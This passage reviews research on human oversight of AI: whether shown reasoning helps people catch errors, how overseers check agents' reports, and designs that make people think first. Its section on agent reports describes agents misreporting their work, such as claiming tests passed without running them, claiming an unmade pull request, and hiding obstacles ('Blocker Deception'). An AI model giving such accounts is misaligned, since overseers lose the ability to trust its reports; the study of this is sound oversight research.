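| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

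People in every group used the extra score, and agreed with the AI less often once they had it. But among those who saw the AI's reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. The AI had never seen the score, so its reasoning could not include how to weigh it and gave people no good reason to defer on that point. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, which suggests that shortening it would not solve the problem.

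The loss of accuracy is smaller than it may look. The gain in the last row is the difference between the two halves of the experiment. Displayed reasoning slightly improved people's decisions in the first half, when deferring to the AI was sensible, so some of the smaller gain reflects a better start. Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning, and all three lines in the long version ended in the same recommendation. A raw trace that repeatedly switched between recommendations might have persuaded people less.

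### Which errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning so they knew what readers should find. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or flawed in one of three ways: it left out an important step, contradicted itself, or mentioned something that was not in the picture or description.

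Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. The last column shows discrimination (*d′*), calculated from the researchers' figures by counting reports of an error in sound reasoning as false alarms.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
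| Sound | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.44 |

Readers distinguished reasoning with a missing step from sound reasoning about half as well as they did reasoning with the other flaws. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, but to notice a missing step, readers have to work out what the argument needed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they didn't really overlook a fault.

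These rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would notice errors, because the researchers asked people directly whether there was one. Omissions were the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of six models, so people were worst at finding the kind of error they are most likely to encounter.

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.1 against 3.2), while people who reported the error gave an average rating of 2.0. Finding the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disagreed with a moral verdict may also have looked harder for a fault or been readier to report one.

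AI checkers also have this weakness. Six models given the same task caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. In a further test, telling the checker to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, which covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of them.

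| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct text | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

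Participants most often preferred a plan followed by a solution, but they found only 57.1% of the errors in that format, compared with 95.5% in plain steps. A plan makes a text look organised, but it also separates what the model says it will do from where it does it, so readers have more to compare. Breaking the problem into smaller ones worked nearly as well as plain steps for locating errors. Participants most often chose this format as the best for critical evaluation, but it also produced the most false alarms.

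Lim and colleagues' exact ranking of the formats needs confirmation. Each participant judged each format only once in this test, and only some of those judgements were of correct texts, so the difference in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems is only three or four people. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had just read a correct version could spot an error in the next one by comparing them, which a normal user can't do.

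### Why radiologists did better

The strongest evidence in favour of displayed reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

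One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

| | Diagnosis only | Five possibilities | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Doctors' gain over working without AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
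| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step explanations raised the doctors' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). The second result is less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for differences in the doctors' experience and skills.

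Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped doctors recognise and correct the AI's errors. That fits the comparison with the list of five, since doctors who saw the list usually accepted a wrong first suggestion. It doesn't fit the comparison with a diagnosis alone, because doctors in both groups followed the AI about 30% of the time when it was wrong. These rates are based on no more than five AI errors in each format.

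When the explanation was sound, the doctors followed a right diagnosis about 90% of the time, whether or not they were shown the reasoning steps. When the explanation was faulty, they followed a right diagnosis 94.0% of the time if shown the steps and 81.2% if not. Doctors who were checking each step should have become more doubtful when one was wrong, even though the diagnosis happened to be right.

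Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to explain its diagnosis step by step. It got one more case right out of 20 than when asked only for a diagnosis. If it otherwise got the same cases right, that could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

The researchers checked for this in two ways and got different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. They note that the second check removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

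Expertise probably explains some of the contrast with other experiments. A radiologist can tell whether a scan shows the mass the AI describes and whether that mass suggests cancer, but most people can't. Being a doctor isn't enough, though, because the primary care physicians in the dermatology study gained no more from explanations than from a prediction alone.

Park's participants missed most of the omissions even with the picture in front of them, so having an image to check against isn't enough either. Having both the scan and the knowledge to interpret it may have helped the radiologists. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, reading the reasoning carefully couldn't reveal how much the missing personality score mattered. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no experiment has yet varied expertise separately from the chance to check.

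The type of text may matter as well. The radiologists read explanations rather than raw reasoning traces. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the text gives the diagnosis first and then lists the findings that support it. The success of this format supports giving specialists short, orderly explanations, but it provides little evidence about the effect of showing them everything a model wrote before answering.

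### Sources, contradictions and expressed uncertainty

If people rarely find errors by reading the reasoning alone, other cues might prompt them to check. After the think-aloud sessions, Kim and colleagues tested two such cues in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

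| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. The combination may still be better for a more reliable AI. If the rates in the table held, sources alone would produce more right answers than the combination only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

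The scores in the last column are low partly because the questions were hard. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain all of the difference. The sources were also unusually good, all of them real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Fabricated or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better supported without giving the reader any way to correct it.

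The other cue was a contradiction within the explanation. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the true share is roughly half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may also have been easier to get right.

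Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions for readers. However, Conklin and North cite research in which highlighting the facts a model's reasoning relied on helped people recognise right answers but made wrong ones more persuasive.

A model can also signal doubt through its wording. Park and colleagues wrote their moral reasoning in three tones: hedged (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutral, and confident (with words such as "definitely" and "obvious"). Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement and trust hardly changed across the three tones.

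The researchers take this to mean that confident wording made people less likely to spot flaws. But the three rates average about 46%, which is close to the average for all the texts, including the sound ones (48%), and well below the average for the flawed texts alone (58%), so they seem to include false alarms. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report an error without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

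*Seeing the reasoning* (2026) gave 68 people a fact-checking task and varied the wording, whether the reasoning was correct, and when it appeared. Correct reasoning raised trust and confidence, but so did expressions of certainty. People could therefore trust a model that always sounds certain as much as one that reasons well.

Uncertain wording is useful only if it appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were, especially when explanations were long. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. A loan officer can use the word "possibly" to decide which files to check if the AI writes it mainly in cases where it is often wrong, but not if it writes it in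 every case.

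## Can people check an AI agent's work from its own account of it?

In the small studies so far, people who read an AI agent's account of its work missed about half of its mistakes. A better-organised display made them faster and more confident but didn't help them find more errors. Taking part while the agent works gives people more control, but it takes time and hasn't clearly led to better results.

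### What an overseer sees

Someone overseeing an agent has to assess a series of actions, often without having watched them happen, while someone reading a language model's reasoning has only one answer to assess. Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They ask an agent how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The table shows what they might see.

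| Record | When it appears | In the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work | Find the pass prices, find the ticket prices, compare the totals |
| Request for approval | Before a step that is hard to undo | Permission to pay, if the family had asked the agent to buy the passes |
| Action trace | During the work | Each page opened and button pressed, often with screenshots |
| Summary | After a group of steps | "Found the ticket prices" |
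| Final report | At the end | The amount saved and how the agent worked it out |

Requiring approval can stop an agent from spending money or deleting files, but it wouldn't catch a wrong price here, because looking up prices is harmless and wouldn't need approval.

An AI agent writes its own plan, summaries and final report. The software around it can record its actions independently, but many displays put the agent's descriptions next to the screenshots, and the two may not match. In one test, an agent ordering a pizza wrote that it had added three items to the cart. The overseer believed it, but the cart held only two.

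### Too much detail or too little

A full trace soon becomes too long to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found a median of 59 actions per coding-agent session. At 20 seconds per action, checking them all would take about 20 minutes, which may be longer than doing a small task by hand. A summary is much quicker to read, but it can hide mistakes in how the agent carried out a step. An agent could write "Found the ticket prices" whether it read the child's price on an aquarium's website or guessed it.

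The pizza order comes from the first of three Microsoft Research studies described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. They worked with Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing agents that use a web browser. It provides all the records in the table above and lets users edit the plan or take over the browser.

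In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

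Some of the choices had no single right answer. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed each wanted to use a different figure: the average, the highest or the weekend price. The family's request didn't specify which one to use, so the agent had to choose. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

This study tested only one display, so it can't show how many of these errors a better one would have exposed. But people also check agents lightly when using other interfaces. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu with 17 developers, who mostly oversaw their agents through spot checks and rules of thumb.

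### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one requirement might be a price for each member of the family, and one assumption might be that the family lived outside Washington.

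Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could always open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged right answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

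People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because "open the aquarium's website, find the prices, add them up" is a sensible plan even if the agent misread a price. The specification drew attention to what the answer depended on, but some participants felt lost without the order of events and went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

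The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had the easiest errors to find. On wrong answers, the best and worst summaries differed by six judgements out of 23. Participants also ranked the summaries against the standard Magentic-UI display, which they liked least overall. But those who ranked the designs for checking put the standard display first because of its detail.

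### Faster checks, but no more errors found

The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

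The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, for example, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the standard display and 229.6 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so:

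*g = (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65*

The minus sign means the new display was faster. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Standard display | New display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
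| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, errors missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answers accepted (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from accepting two right answers they had rejected with the standard display.

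More worryingly, with the new display people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones. With the standard display they were less confident in the wrong ones (3.6 against 5.0), so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have raised confidence, but they didn't test the interface without the ticks. The ticks were based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got one. One participant complained that the system always seemed "100% confident".

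The samples are too small to answer most of these questions. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time on caught errors includes a slight slowdown. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if every judgement were independent, even though one person could contribute two. A comparison of 13 caught errors with 13 others would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation.

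The setting may also have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. Many participants redid the task on the web, which would help them equally with either display, and several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. These studies are better evidence of how people come to accept a wrong answer than of how often they do.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Even a careful reader can't find an error in a final report if the agent left out the relevant fact. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents leave out, using 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, its final message and the software's log of the agent's actions.

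On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This share is low largely because the messages were short. The typical message made four claims about 59 actions, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated 12 files" could count as only one. A good report should leave out routine steps anyway. The figure shows how little of the process a reader can reconstruct, but not whether the agent left out anything important.

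A report that omits many of the agent's actions is also only a weak sign that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

An agent's plan is also an unreliable guide to what it did. In sessions with a recoverable plan, agents dropped about 28% of the steps they had announced. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may learn something while working that makes a step pointless. Developers were no more likely to correct the work of agents that strayed from their plans than of agents that followed them. But the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

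The researchers measured this by sorting plans, actions and claims into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated:

*share of the report that fits the plan, in order − share that fits the log, in order*

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it, edits it and reads it again. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. All its claims match the plan and half match the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median score across sessions was zero, but scores tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). Some of that correlation may arise because both measures compare the same plan and log. The scores are also coarse because there are only six types and about four claims per report.

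Individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

Nobody knows how common unsupported claims are in these sessions. A language model judged 35% of the claims to be unsupported, but when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%, so they draw no conclusion from the 35%. About a third of all claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug. For these, they suggest that software could search the log for an action that verified the outcome and flag the claim if there was none.

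Agents may also fail to mention that something stopped them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

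The missing youth price was an obstacle of this kind. If the agent had written "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it" beside the final figure, the family would have known exactly what to check. Instructing an agent to disclose obstacles takes little effort and seems to work, but the overseer still depends on the agent to follow the instruction. Software could add a second safeguard by listing failed steps directly from the log, although it might not flag a guess as a failure.

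### Taking part while the agent works

An overseer could instead check each decision as the agent makes it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an Excel agent called Pista that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows and explains the formula, and the user can ask questions, correct that step, or try an alternative without losing the original.

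Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They met 53% of the tasks' requirements with Pista and 50% with the other version. They found 2.1 problems per session with Pista, compared with 1.75, but the count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference.

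Participants explained what the agent had done more fully when they used Pista, but Pista had just explained each step to them. They also felt more in control and trusted it more. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, which could be a problem if the agent's work is no more accurate.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in the work, and that better ways of reviewing finished work won't be enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared Pista with a bare summary rather than a well-designed review display, such as the specification. They also don't report how long people took, so we don't know how much time the pauses added.

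*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly.

| Task | Neither | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
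| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show when each kind of involvement helps. For the currency exchanges, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent then carried out only one. Approving steps couldn't fix this, because the missing transaction was never presented for approval. Someone had to notice the fault in the plan, but 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

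The plan for the alarm was already correct, so editing it could not improve it, and some people made it worse. For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People asked to approve that choice could compare it with what they wanted, and the trip was the only task in which approving steps significantly improved the result.

Taking part did not help people judge when to trust the agent. In all four groups, trust in the plan was appropriate only about half the time. However, He and colleagues used a strict standard that counted trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, even for a credit card payment that the agent completed correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

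People who did both jobs found the work more demanding and took longer. The researchers had planned for a 30-minute study and paid this group for an extra ten minutes. Taken at face value, this group's two-point advantage over no involvement means more than an hour of extra work for each additional task done correctly, and the true advantage could be zero. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would leave fewer errors for people to fix, so approving every step would probably achieve even less, except where a single mistake could do serious harm.

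For most tasks, staying constantly involved therefore seems a poor use of people's time, but they may gain a lot from stepping in at a few well-chosen points. The family could say in seconds whether they live in Washington and which days they prefer to visit. Participants in the first Microsoft study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption. The agent can't ask everything at the start, because it only discovers during its search that the youth price is missing. It could pause then, since a guessed price changes the answer, and list its less important assumptions beside the final figure.

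## Does making people think before they see the AI's answer reduce overreliance?

Making people think first sometimes reduces overreliance. In a 2021 experiment, people followed less of an AI's wrong advice when they had to wait for the advice, ask for it or give their own answer first, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Later studies have found little benefit, and in one, answering first increased overreliance. Showing people the evidence for and against each option without a recommendation looks more promising, but it takes them longer and few experiments have tested it.

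### How the designs work

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*, and researchers have adapted them to AI advice. Some designs add a step before the reader sees the advice, while others change what the advice contains. The table shows what a loan officer would encounter in each design.

| Design | What the loan officer meets | Intended effect |
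|---|---|---|
| Answer first | She records her decision, then sees the AI's and may change hers | She has a view of her own to compare with the advice |
| Delay | The advice appears after 30 seconds | She starts to form a view while waiting |
| On request | The advice appears only if she clicks a button | She reads it because she chose to see it |
| Questions | She must answer a question, such as what the AI has assumed about the applicant's income | She looks for weak points |
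| Evidence for and against | She sees what supports and what counts against both approval and refusal, with no recommendation | She does the weighing herself |
| Contrast with her likely answer | "You may want to approve because of the income, but the debts outweigh it" | She learns where her own reasoning may go wrong |

### The 2021 experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs on 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

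The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people's success rate more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

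Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, though it could still be worthwhile if the AI's errors did more harm than ignoring its good advice. The threshold is rough because it rests on rounded averages.

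Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), although the differences in trust and in desire for frequent use were small and not statistically significant. The people who most trusted or liked their system did worst when it was wrong. A company that chose between these designs by asking its staff which they preferred would probably pick one that led them to accept more of the AI's errors.

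People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among them and from 3% to 6% among everyone else. But the two groups gained almost equally on picking the ingredient alone.

### Does it help to answer first?

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) reports a direct test with about 300 people. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out. An AI gave the right prediction for 11 of them. Some participants saw its prediction at once, while others had to make their own prediction first.

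The researchers found no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance. The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who answered first as for the others. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8. In the dermatology study, by contrast, deference was slightly higher when people saw the advice first, though the difference was not reliable.

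The definition of overreliance may account for part of the difference. Spillner and colleagues used the traditional definition, which also counts people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Someone who gives a wrong answer and then sees the AI agree has little reason to reconsider. In a related analysis of people who answered first, when the AI agreed with their answer, participants changed it in fewer than 1% of cases. All participants in the dermatology study also saw how confident the AI was, which might have helped them decide when to keep their own answer. The student task had only four wrong predictions, so one or two unusual students could have affected the result.

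The contrast with the 2021 experiment is easier to explain, because anyone who studied the photograph first could see the bread that the AI had overlooked. A student's grades and debts don't reveal the AI's error in this way, so thinking first only produces another uncertain forecast. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying how visible the errors are.

Stakes may matter too, since participants in the student task faced no real consequences. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were more likely to override an AI when money was at stake. In one comparison without money at stake, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without an AI and 1% of the time with its advice. A screen that requires a first answer should therefore accept "I don't know", or it will record guesses as opinions.

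Experts who judge first still move towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, and further under time pressure. For example, an expert who estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end at about 30%. Moving halfway can be sensible if both estimates are equally good, so the size of the shift measures the AI's influence, not overreliance. Outside expert work, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either position.

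When people answer first and the AI sees their answer, it may repeat that answer back to them. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians working with an AI, compared 29 cases in which the AI gave the first opinion with 29 in which it gave the second. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and 48% when it went second. Nearly all the clinicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident. Clinicians may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating what they told it, so the AI should produce its opinion before it receives theirs.

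### Questions and other prompts

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six mechanisms with 108 people, 18 for each. Participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw one of the following:

- a text explanation
- a picture with the important areas highlighted
- the AI's confidence, alongside an estimate of their own
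- a request to state their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions written by the AI to make them reflect
- a chart of their past performance and the AI's

Answering first did not protect participants well from overreliance. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they ended with a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. They ended with the right answer in the other 54%, a share called relative self-reliance. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases, a relative AI reliance of 42%.

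Displaying confidence levels is the only one of the six mechanisms that the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy. The reflective questions and the request to state one's own confidence brought no significant improvement. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which mechanisms produced some of the other results, so a full ranking would be unreliable. The tests also looked for improvement within each small group, which can't show that one mechanism worked better than another.

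Asking people questions about an AI's plan has had similarly weak results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

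People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if questions more helpful.

Even that ranking is uncertain. The group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate in the raw comparison, but the least accurate once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The order of tasks from easy to hard also reverses between the two analyses, so the researchers may have scored right answers as wrong in one of them.

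Forcing has also failed on a professional judgement, assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a study of 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking.

### Contrasting explanations

Most explanations argue for the AI's answer without considering what the reader already thinks. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built explanations around the reader's probable mistake. Their task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. The system worked in four steps:

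1. It scored each exercise for how well it suited the person's abilities, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices. The top exercise became the recommendation.
2. It scored the exercises again with weights learned from lay people's choices, to predict which other exercise a reader would probably pick.
3. It compared the two exercises on each factor: *difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely choice)*.
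4. A language model put the factors that differed into words. For someone who wants to lose weight, it might explain that running gives the heart more of a workout than pilates.

The 628 participants also did similar tasks without help before and after the main task. Their later scores, adjusted for their earlier ones, were 47% for people who had read contrastive explanations, 39% for those who had read ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI. People therefore learned something about exercise from the explanations and remembered it for at least a few minutes.

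Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions whether or not the explanation was contrastive. When people answered first and the AI then contrasted its choice with theirs, they followed 59%, and they also felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. The experiment also gave contrastive explanations little chance to help, because whenever the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its suggestion with an even worse exercise and never mentioned the right one.

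### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that contrastive explanations still justify the machine's choice, because they present only evidence for it and against the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the decision maker picks an option to examine and the system presents the evidence for and against it. The decision maker can then examine other options, and the system need not recommend any of them. Miller argues that this resembles how experts work, since they tend to think of a few likely answers by intuition and then test each one. He also warns against designs that try to suppress intuition, which is often fast and accurate in experienced people.

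Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the *weight of evidence*, a standard measure in statistics:

*weight = log (chance of seeing this fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)*

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had an earlier late payment, compared with 10% of those who repay. A late payment then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers had a steady job, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7, which counts against default. The officer sees both weights and decides how to interpret them.

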